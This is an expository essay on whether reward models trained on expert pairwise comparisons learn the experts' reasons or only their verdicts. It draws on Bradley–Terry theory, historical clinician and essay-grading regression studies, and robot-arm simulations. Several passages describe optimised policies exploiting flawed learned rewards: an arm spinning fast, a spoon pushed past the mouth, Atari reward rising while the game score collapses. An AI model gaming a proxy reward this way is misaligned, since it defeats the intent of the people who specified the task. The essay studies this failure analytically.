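# Whether reward models trained on expert comparisons learn experts' reasons or only their verdicts

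## Reward models, expert comparisons and what counts as learning a reason

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers of language models use it to score answers or to train other models, since people cannot grade the large number of answers that such training produces. Training a model this way is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, describe human judgement as inconsistent and often inaccessible, and the reward model as a proxy for it. The proxy is more valuable when the judges are experts such as physicians, whose time is expensive, but it is also harder to check, because the people who train the model usually lack the experts' knowledge.

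A reward model can predict a physician's choices well while relying on something the physician never considered. Whether this has happened, and how anyone could tell, depends first on what each comparison records.

### From a comparison to a loss

In a comparison, a judge reads a prompt, such as a patient's question, and two answers to it, then picks one. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer as a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻). The order of the answers records the verdict. The dataset includes the judge's reason and any doubts only if the people who collected the data asked for them separately. A judge who ranks four answers supplies six triples. In some datasets, no judge compared the pair. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), for example, uses Reddit stories and treats the story with more votes as the preferred one.

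Most reward models get from triples to scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the probability of a verdict depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, which is the same as minimising this loss over the N triples in the data:

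$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. In the second case, the pair also pushes the scores about seven times as hard in the next update. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Since only differences enter the formula, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the sum, and a score of 7 has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

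The model is a strong simplification. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number sums up an answer, and that it makes no difference which annotator gave the verdict. Real data often violate these assumptions. For expert comparisons, the assumption about annotators probably matters most. If half of a panel of cardiologists prefer the cautious answer and the other half the direct one, each for a consistent reason, the best available prediction is 0.5, and the data look the same as if the panel had tossed coins.

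*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the average divergence between the true probability of each verdict and the model's probability, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the Bradley–Terry form fits the data, an ideal learner gets the probabilities exactly right for the kinds of pairs that judges compared. If it does not fit, training ends at the closest Bradley–Terry model. In both cases, the training target consists of verdict probabilities and pair frequencies, and includes no information about why a judge chose one answer over the other. The guarantee does not extend to pairs that never occur in the data.

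### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer and no explanation. Its builders start from a pretrained language model, whose internal layers turn a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, the hidden representation h. They add a final layer that multiplies each entry of h by a weight and sums the results. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes this score as r = ⟨u, h⟩, where u is the list of weights. Training adjusts u and usually the earlier layers as well.

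A generative reward model is a language model that gives its verdict as text. It usually writes a rationale first, although Raychev, Lile and Rafailov also trained a kind that outputs only the letter A or B. Methods for training these models have moved from careful prompting to imitation of written judgements and then to reinforcement learning, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Outcome-only training rewards the model only for the correct verdict. As Chen, Huang and colleagues point out in *RightDiff* (2026), all sampled judgements with the correct verdict then receive the same reward, regardless of their rationales. The training signal therefore gives a generative model no more help in learning experts' reasons than it gives a scalar one. Rationale-augmented training tries to change that by also using written reasons, either as text to imitate or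 as a standard for scoring the model's own rationale.

Much of this reinforcement learning uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *RM-R1* (2025) describes how GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. Training then makes outputs above the average more probable and outputs below it less probable. If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, the group gives no learning signal.

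The purpose of either kind of reward model is usually to train a policy, the model that will write answers for users. With a scalar reward model, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

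The second term penalises the policy π for moving away from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler option, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score.

A generative reward model that compares answers fits more naturally with a training method that uses verdicts directly. Raychev and colleagues drew two answers from the current policy, obtained a verdict for each order of the answers, and discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. They then trained the policy on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and repeated the cycle with new answers.

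In both arrangements the policy moves towards whatever earns a high score, which may lead it to answers quite unlike those the judges compared. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an example from Atari games. When an agent learned to play against a frozen reward model, the predicted reward rose during training while the actual game score collapsed.

### Three things called an expert's reason

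Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A is to try paracetamol instead, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. Answer B is to take ibuprofen with food. A cardiologist picks A and writes "more thorough" in the comment box.

Her comment is a rationale. The reason that operated is whatever moved her to choose A. It may have been the warning about bleeding or A's tidy layout, which she may not have noticed was influencing her. The reason that justifies the verdict is whatever makes A the better answer. Here that is the danger of bleeding, which would justify choosing A even if she had tossed a coin.

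A reward model can match one of these and miss the others. If layout swayed the cardiologist and the model learned to score layout, it learned her operating reason but not the justifying reason. If the model somehow learned to score the risk of bleeding, it acquired a better reason than hers. A generative reward model that learned to write "more thorough" under answers like A would reproduce her rationale without having learned either her operating reason or the justifying reason. So the claim that a model "learned the expert's reasons" is ambiguous unless one specifies which sense is meant.

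These senses of "reason" also call for different evidence. If the expert wrote a rationale, anyone can read it. Finding the operating reason requires seeing how the expert's verdicts change when the answers change. The justifying reason depends on medical facts, and the verdicts are at best evidence of it.

Chen and colleagues come close to drawing these distinctions. They separate material differences between two answers, which affect factual correctness, sound reasoning or compliance with an explicit instruction, from immaterial ones, such as length or decorative formatting that the prompt didn't ask for. They also describe how a reward model can reach the correct preference on the wrong basis. The material differences are justifying reasons. But the paper's general definition of the "right differences" covers whatever is relevant to the preference and valid as evidence for human judgement,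 so it doesn't distinguish what moves people from what ought to move them. In addition, a larger language model wrote the reference lists used in training. Chen and colleagues kept an item when that model's verdict agreed with the human label and its quotations from the answers were accurate, which does not establish that the human annotator had the same thing in mind. They do note a version of this problem in language models. Models that see both answers while drafting criteria often construct the criteria afterwards, to defend a preference already formed.

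### When verdicts do not separate two features

A small example shows why verdicts can fail to determine the reason behind them. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, with each score a weighted sum of features. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this form to work by Springall in 1973.

Suppose each answer has two features, soundness and length. Soundness is 1 if the medical content is right and 0 otherwise, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The score is w₁ × soundness + w₂ × length. Every pair in the training data compares a sound, long answer with an unsound, short one, and experts prefer the sound, long answer 88% of the time.

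The difference in score on every training pair is w₁ + w₂, and the loss is smallest when that sum equals 2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and any others that add up to 2 therefore give the same loss. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't determine how it divides between the two weights. On a shifted pair, in which the sound answer is the shorter one, the difference in score becomes w₁ − w₂, which is different for each of these models.

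| Weights (soundness, length) | Probability for the sound answer, training pair | Probability for the sound answer, shifted pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Including pairs of the shifted kind in the training data would distinguish (2, 0) from (0, 2). If experts still preferred the sound answer 88 times in 100 when it was the shorter one, only (2, 0) would minimise the loss on both kinds of pair. But with one such pair in every hundred, the average loss is about 0.37, and it is only about 0.015 higher under (0, 2) than under (2, 0). A few mislabelled pairs or a short training run could prevent such a small difference from affecting which weights the model learns.

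The separating pairs also determine only what the experts' verdicts follow. If the experts had chosen by length, training on the same pairs would drive the weights to (0, 2). The model would then have learned the operating reason correctly, but it would grade medical answers by word count.

Ye and colleagues divide the features of an answer into those that carry the quality people want and spurious ones that merely accompany it in the training data. A model that relies on spurious features, or shortcuts, becomes far less accurate on data where they no longer accompany the preferred answer. Length is the best-known candidate for a shortcut in real preference data. But nobody divides the features of real answers in advance, and whether a feature is spurious can depend on the prompt. Length is a good reason to prefer an answer when the prompt asks for a detailed explanation.

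Verdicts alone therefore determine which reason the model learns only where the data separate the candidate features. Elsewhere, the outcome depends on what the model had learned before it saw any comparisons and on how training proceeds. In the example, suppose both weights start at zero and training follows the gradient of the loss. If the pretrained model represents the two features equally strongly, training ends at (1, 1). If it represents length three times as strongly as soundness, training on the same verdicts ends with length contributing 1.8 of the required 2 and soundness 0.2, because a feature's strength affects both the size of its weight's update and its contribution to the score. The probability for the sound answer on the shifted pair is then 0.17.

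Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that prior learning influences real reward models. They took ten leading open-weight reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models, and had each one score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words for individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words for relationships, such as "love", lower.

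To rule out differences in the data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same roughly 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With a larger dataset, it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma together, and a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. One-word replies to grand questions are presumably rare in preference data, which makes them a good place to look for the influence of pretraining, but they are a poor guide to how the same models would rank two long answers about warfarin.

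In an earlier experiment on ordinary answers, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five language models at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per size. The 25 largest averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so by that measure they were practically interchangeable. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. Ties don't seem to explain all of it, though, because models from other pretraining runs rated the chosen summaries significantly lower than models from the same pretraining run as the chooser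 did.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Reward models are usually tested on held-out comparisons, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Low accuracy means that the model has not learned even the verdicts. High accuracy means that it predicts verdicts from that source, but it cannot show which of two features the model relies on if they always appear together there. In the two-feature example, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) would both pass with the same accuracy.

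A shifted test uses prompts, answers or judges that differ from those in the training source. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a held-out test measures whether the model learned the source's preferences, while a test on another dataset measures whether what it learned is still useful when prompts, styles and annotation habits change. A model that passes a shifted test has not relied wholly on a shortcut that the shift removed, but it may still rely on one that both datasets share.

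A reward model that fails to predict new judges' verdicts may still have learned the first group's reasons, because the new judges may want different things. Results also depend on the kind of shift, so a ranking of reward models from one shifted test may not hold on another. Razin and colleagues compared scalar reward models with "implicit" ones, which take the score from the probability a language model assigns to the answer's exact words, using the same data, loss and starting model for both. The implicit models did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, which fits the paper's finding that they rely more on particular words, but they did as well or better when the test moved from general chat to mathematics and code.

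Editing a single feature is a more direct test. An experimenter can lengthen an answer without changing its medical content, or change a safe dose to a dangerous one without changing the rest of the text, and check whether the score changes. In the two-feature example, lengthening a short answer changes its score by 0 under the weights (2, 0) and by 2 under (0, 2), so this one edit distinguishes them. With real text it is difficult to change only one feature, because deleting a false claim also shortens the answer and may make it less fluent. The test also covers only the model, so the expert would have to see the edited answers to establish whether they respond to the same feature.

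Generative reward models provide further evidence because their rationales can be compared with the experts'. Agreement shows that the model can produce the considerations that experts write down, which is more than a matching verdict shows. But the comparison cannot show whether either text gives the operating reason, meaning what actually moved the expert or produced the model's verdict. Justifying reasons are easier to assess, since a reader who knows the subject can check whether the stated consideration is true and whether it bears on the choice.

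The remaining kind of evidence comes from training a policy on the reward model's scores and examining how it behaves. If the weights are (0, 2), the policy will write longer answers and gain nothing by correcting its errors; if they are (2, 0), the reverse is true. Training can therefore reveal a shortcut that existing test sets did not check for. A good outcome is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a short run or a heavy penalty on drift can keep the policy away from answers on which the reward model is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that the penalty limits how much the policy exploits the reward model's errors but does not correct them.

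The finished policy also has to be judged, often by another model. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed comparisons, at every size tested, than those that output only a letter. When both kinds were used to train policies, the letter-only models produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as judged by a larger reward model. That judge agreed with the Reddit votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs of human stories, but it was also letter-only, so it may have favoured policies trained by letter-only models. The two groups of reward models also differed in how they were trained, one by imitating verdicts and the other with GRPO. The result is good evidence that a reward model's accuracy on fixed comparisons can be a misleading guide to how well it trains policies. It does not identify the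 features on which either group relied, which would require reading or editing the policies' stories.

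## Regression models of clinicians and essay graders, 1960 to 1977

Even before language models, researchers could predict experts' judgements without knowing the experts' reasons. From the 1950s, psychologists fitted regression equations to clinicians' judgements, and in the 1960s a project at the University of Connecticut did the same with teachers' essay grades. These equations had at most a few dozen numerical inputs, all known to the researchers, so it is easier to see what a close fit established than with a reward model that takes whole answers as input.

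*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes an early example that the psychologist Kenneth Hammond published in 1955. Ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted an equation to each clinician's estimates for half of the patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other half. The median correlation between the predictions and the clinicians' estimates was 0.85.

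### Hoffman's paramorphic model

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the general method. Each judge sees every patient as the same list of scores and nothing else, so the researcher knows everything about the patient that could have affected the judgement. Regression then finds the weighted sum of the k scores that best predicts the judgements J:

$$J \approx A_1X_1 + A_2X_2 + \dots + A_kX_k$$

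Hoffman wanted to read the importance of each score to the judge from this equation, but ordinary regression weights can mislead. In one of his examples, the first score correlates 0.4 with the judgements and the second doesn't correlate with them at all, but the two scores correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.566. The second weight would come out the same if that score had never been on the judge's sheet. He therefore proposed relative weights:

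$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i\, r_i}{R^2}$$

Here β is the regression weight in standard units, r is the score's correlation with the judgements, and R is the correlation between the equation's predictions and the judgements. A judge's relative weights add up to 1, so they can be compared between judges. In the example, the first score has a relative weight of 1 and the second has a relative weight of 0.

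The formula doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, though. A judge who actually subtracted the second score from the first in those proportions, with some inconsistency, would produce the same correlations, and the formula would give a relative weight of 0 to a score the judge was using.

Hoffman argued that even if an equation predicted every judgement, one could not conclude that the judge's mental process had been "discovered". Suppose that X + Y predicts a judge's ratings. The square root of X² + Y² + 2XY predicts them equally well, because the two expressions are equal whenever X + Y isn't negative, but it describes a different series of steps. Ratings of new patients could not distinguish these two equations, although the right pairs of answers could distinguish the rival models in the earlier example of soundness and length.

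Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their optical properties show that they are different crystals. Mineralogists call calcite that has formed from aragonite a paramorph. Hoffman compared the regression equation to the chemical formula. The equation explains some properties of the judge and predicts others, but judges with different inner workings can share it.

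He also compared the fitted weights with the judges' accounts of their reasoning. Two people rated the intelligence of 100 persons from nine pieces of information, rated them again several days later, and then divided 100 points among the nine according to how much each had mattered. For Judge 15, the equation's predictions correlated 0.948 with the ratings, which is about as high as the judge's consistency allowed, since the two rounds of ratings correlated only 0.876. Yet this judge's points differed markedly from the fitted weights on three of the nine items. For Judge 18, the equation predicted less well, at 0.829, but the points and the fitted weights agreed closely. Two judges are too few to establish a pattern, but Judge 15 shows that an equation can predict someone's ratings almost perfectly even when its weights differ from that person's account.

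A third case came from a doctoral study of counselling psychologists who judged sociability from eight personality scales. One of them, psychologist D, said he looked for an overall pattern, read some scales in pairs, and mostly ignored scores near the average. Hoffman built an equation based on this description, multiplying pairs of scales together and emphasising extreme scores. It correlated 0.88 with D's judgements, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. D had also assigned more importance to the paired scales than the fitted weights indicated. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he warned against drawing conclusions from a sample of one. The products may also have been a poor translation of what D had said.

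### When the equation is more accurate than the clinician

Hoffman was concerned only with whether his equations matched the judges. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether an equation fitted to a person's judgements could be more accurate than that person. He used 861 profiles from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and each had been clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated every profile from least to most psychotic.

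For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 MMPI scales to the psychologist's ratings, without using the actual diagnoses. He then correlated the ratings and the weighted sum separately with the diagnoses, and called each correlation validity.

| | Validity of the clinician's ratings | Validity of the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of the 29 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
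| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 clinicians' ratings pooled | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The equation was more valid than the clinician it was modelled on in 86 per cent of cases. The figure was the same when Goldberg fitted the equations on half of the profiles and tested both parties on the other half, so the result did not depend on testing the equations on the profiles used to fit them. The figure fell to 79 per cent when he used a seventh of the profiles for fitting, and to 72 per cent when he used a tenth, or 86 profiles. However, the average advantage in validity was only 0.02 or 0.03, and in one of the seven patient samples the typical clinician was clearly better than the equation.

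An identity from Hammond's group, the lens model equation, explains how a copy can outdo the original:

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{equation}} = G R_e$$

R_e, which was 0.46, is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the scales. R_s, which averaged 0.77, is the correlation between a clinician's ratings and the equation fitted to them. G, which was 0.68, measures how closely the clinician's equation matches the best one. C, which was 0.08, measures whether the clinician's departures from a weighted sum are in the right direction.

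With these averages, the equation's validity is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The clinician's first term is 77 per cent of that, or 0.24, because the ratings don't follow the equation exactly. Tiredness, boredom and distraction make people rate the same profile differently on different days, and this random variation can only lower their accuracy. The second term adds about 0.05, because some departures from the equation reflected real information about the patients. The total is 0.29, close to the 0.28 that Goldberg observed.

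The pooled ratings support this explanation. Averaging over 29 people cancels most of their random variation, so an equation can improve little on the average. Here the equation was slightly less valid than the pooled ratings.

The equation was therefore more accurate than the clinicians because it was consistent, even though it left out something they got right. A model's higher accuracy than an expert is no evidence that it has the expert's reasons. Goldberg thought such equations were probably somewhat inappropriate for explaining how clinicians combine information.

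Goldberg describes an experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson taught participants to evaluate 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. The experimenters set the correct answers using a rule in which the importance of one property depended on the others. After training, one participant's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones. A weighted sum fitted to that participant's answers was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89, even though it could not express the rule the participant had been learning.

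Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even random linear models are superior to real judges. If random weights can outperform a judge, a model can do so without learning anything from that judge. A fitted equation does, however, reliably copy a judge's systematic errors. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the equation will also weight that information wrongly.

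Dhami and Mumpower quote Hammond and his colleagues concluding in 1964 that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical to multiple regression, in content as well as in function. By 1996 Hammond regretted having put so much emphasis on regression as a model of how people organise information. Other researchers had by then begun to describe judgements with simple rules quite unlike regression, some of which imply that a decision rests on a single cue. Dhami and Ayton later fitted such rules successfully to the bail decisions of British judges. If a weighted sum of many cues and a rule with one cue can both predict the same decisions well, we cannot tell from predictive accuracy which of them the judge used.

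### Page's proxes and trins

Clinicians in these studies worked from the same numbers that went into the equation. Ellis Page's essay-grading program, begun in December 1964, had to use measurements that no teacher would make to predict the grades teachers gave after reading the text. Page coined two words for this difference in the 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox" is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

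At least four teachers graded each of 272 essays by American school students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program measured 30 proxes, including essay length, commas, spelling errors and average word length. Regression then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' overall grades. The grades correlated most strongly with variation in word length (0.53), average word length (0.51) and the number of common words (−0.48). Their correlation with spelling errors was only −0.21. The weighted combination of all 30 proxes had a correlation of 0.71 with the grades.

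Page fitted the program's weights on 138 essays and tested the program on 138 others, by different students. He printed the correlations among the program and four teachers without identifying the judges, and invited readers to guess which was the computer. The correlations all fell between 0.44 and 0.61, so the program agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with one another.

Critics had told Page that a computer might grade spelling and punctuation but would fail at grading originality. In 1966 he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity. Eight teachers rated each essay. The same 30 proxes predicted the creativity ratings (0.71) about as well as the mechanics ratings (0.69). Page attributed the remaining difficulty with creativity to the teachers, whose creativity ratings were the least reliable of the five.

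The result contradicts the critics' prediction but does not answer their objection, because none of the 30 measurements concerns whether an idea is new. The program could predict creativity ratings because students whom teachers found creative also tended to write in a measurably different way.

Page distinguished simulating a rating, which need not reproduce how people arrive at it, from what he called master analysis, the accurate and deep analysis of the essay itself. He placed his early work in the first category and acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not have changed the word lengths, the commas or the count of common words. Essay length had the largest weight, so a student could also have raised the grade by padding the essay, whether or not this improved the writing. Testing the program on more essays by students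 who had never heard of it would not have exposed either weakness.

Page still drew this distinction when discussing later versions of his software. Education Week (1995) reported on a study in which the software was tuned on 1,014 essays from a set of 1,314. Page told the newspaper that the goal was to measure the trins but that the proxes did a good job.

The article also mentions that human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. That correlation alone cannot show whether the raters were rewarding better-developed writing or swayed by length itself.

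### Whether judges can report what moved them

Hoffman asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues, and many researchers followed him in comparing stated weights with fitted ones. Dhami and Mumpower cite Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of work on such models for the finding that a fitted equation contains about three cues on average. They add that most studies found participants using fewer cues than they had available. A judge who spreads 100 points over nine cues when three have most of the weight will overstate the other six. Consistent with this, several studies found that participants could not state their weights accurately.

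Comparing stated weights with fitted weights assumes that the fitted weights show what influenced the judge, but Hoffman had explained why they might not. When the two disagree, either could be wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, avoided this problem with experiments. They changed one feature of a situation for some participants, measured its effect on responses, and asked participants what had influenced them. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when interviewers asked about it directly.

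In the most informative of their experiments, by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers independently varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee at the interview, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, estimated how such details would affect their opinion of someone.

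For ratings of intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the five details. The correlations were 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for liking. The observers were about as accurate as the participants on each quality, and their estimates correlated between 0.77 and 0.99 with the participants' reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgement usually apply a common theory about what causes such judgements, rather than looking inward. Such explanations are right when the theory happens to fit, as it did for intelligence, where people expect credentials to affect the judgement and they did.

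On this account, a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The same standard could apply to experts' rationales. If the cardiologist in the warfarin example writes that answer A warns of bleeding, she is probably right about what moved her, because she was trained to look for that. But a colleague who knew only the question might have predicted the same comment. If a tidy layout swayed her, she would be unaware of its influence, like the people choosing stockings.

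There are good reasons to interpret these findings cautiously. The participants were mostly students, making judgements for which they did not have years of training. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they say their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. In the job-application experiment, each correlation was calculated from five pairs of averages, one per detail, so the low ones are very imprecise. Critics who reanalysed that experiment found evidence that people have some access to their own reasoning.

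*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) defends self-reports more broadly. It calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and incomplete, and argues that their data are undermined by demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants how to answer. It also objects to the use of observers, because agreement between observers and participants does not prove that both relied on the same theory. A participant could know her own reasons and an observer could guess them correctly. This objection is fair for the ratings of intelligence but weaker for the ratings of liking, where the two groups agreed with each other and neither matched the measured effects.

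The more constructive defence came from Reilly and Doherty, in experiments of 1989 and 1992 described by Dhami and Mumpower. They showed people several sets of weights, each describing someone's way of judging, and asked them to pick out their own rather than state it. People were quite successful at this. A theory that everyone shares would not help much in telling one's own weights from another person's, so the result suggests that judges know something about themselves that they cannot easily put into numbers or words. Experts who explain their choice between two answers in a comment box have to put that knowledge into words, the form in which it is hardest to give.

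## Simulated tasks where the true reward is known

Hoffman and Page could show that an equation predicted judgements, but neither could look up the rule the judges had followed. In a simulation, researchers can write that rule themselves. Tien, He and colleagues did this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) for several small control tasks, most of them with robot arms. A formula, the true reward, decided which of two attempts at a task was better, and a reward model had to learn from these verdicts alone. The formula both produced and justified each verdict, so a model that learned something else had learned the wrong reason. The networks were tiny even for 2022, but the study remains the cleanest controlled test of whether a model that predicts verdicts has learned the reasons for them.

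### Robot arms and synthetic verdicts

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Reacher has the simplest true reward, which deducts points for distance from the target and for the force applied at the joints:

$$R = -\lVert \text{fingertip} - \text{target} \rVert - \lVert \text{torque} \rVert^2$$

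Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on the true reward. To get attempts of varying quality, they made the policy act at random on a fixed share of steps, ranging from none to all. Each attempt produced a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. They paired every trajectory with every other and used the true reward to decide which was better. This gave 52,326 comparisons from 324 trajectories. Another 60 trajectories gave 1,770 pairs for the held-out test.

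The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. It took a list of numbers describing one moment and output a score. The sum of these scores over a trajectory went into the Bradley–Terry formula. In Reacher, the list had 13 numbers. The true reward used five of them, and the other eight, such as the joints' turning speeds, were distractors. The researchers then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps and measured its total under the true reward.

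### Accurate on held-out pairs, wrong when optimised

| Task | Held-out accuracy | True reward, policy trained on learned reward | True reward, policy trained on true reward | Success rates of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

The researchers also scored both policies with the learned reward, to check whether the bad policy was bad only because policy training had failed to find good behaviour. The bad policy scored higher than the good one in both tasks, by 45.0 to 3.4 in Reacher and 277 to 124 in Feeding. Policy training had therefore worked, and the fault was in the learned reward. A reward can have high held-out accuracy and still rank failure above success.

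The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the comparisons, joint speed was slightly correlated with true reward, and the reward model had learned a small positive weight on speed. As an invented example, suppose this weight is 0.05 and speeds in the comparisons range from 0 to 2. Speed then adds at most 0.1 to the score at any moment, which is too little to change many verdicts. A policy that spins at a speed of 200 gains 10, perhaps more than it could gain by reaching for the target.

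In Feeding, the reward model made a different kind of error: it misused a feature that belongs in the true reward, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In most trajectories the spoon approached from the front, where the signed gap between spoon and mouth shrinks along with the distance. The model learned to reward a smaller signed gap, which keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. A list of the features the model relied on could have matched the true list on this point even though the model was wrong about how the feature affects the reward.

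In both tasks, optimisation led the policy to states that the comparisons did not cover, where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low. The held-out pairs came from the same noisy expert as the training pairs, so they contained few or no such states.

### Irrelevant features, noisy verdicts and hidden features

The researchers next varied what the reward model could see and how reliable its judge was. In Reacher, the policy improved almost linearly as they removed distractors. Held-out accuracy also rose slightly, so the original comparisons contained some evidence against the distractors, unlike those in the earlier example, where soundness and length always occurred together. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main error concerned a relevant feature.

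They also simulated four imperfect judges. The first chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities and so contradicted the true reward in just under 3 per cent of pairs. The second gave the wrong verdict at random in 10 per cent of pairs, the third discounted the earlier part of each trajectory, and the fourth skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. Noise made the policies much worse, but held-out accuracy stayed high, and for the first and fourth judges it was at least as high as for a perfect judge. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent accuracy that had learned from less data. Some experts probably judge like the fourth judge. If physicians compare only competent answers, their verdicts provide little information about how to score incompetent ones.

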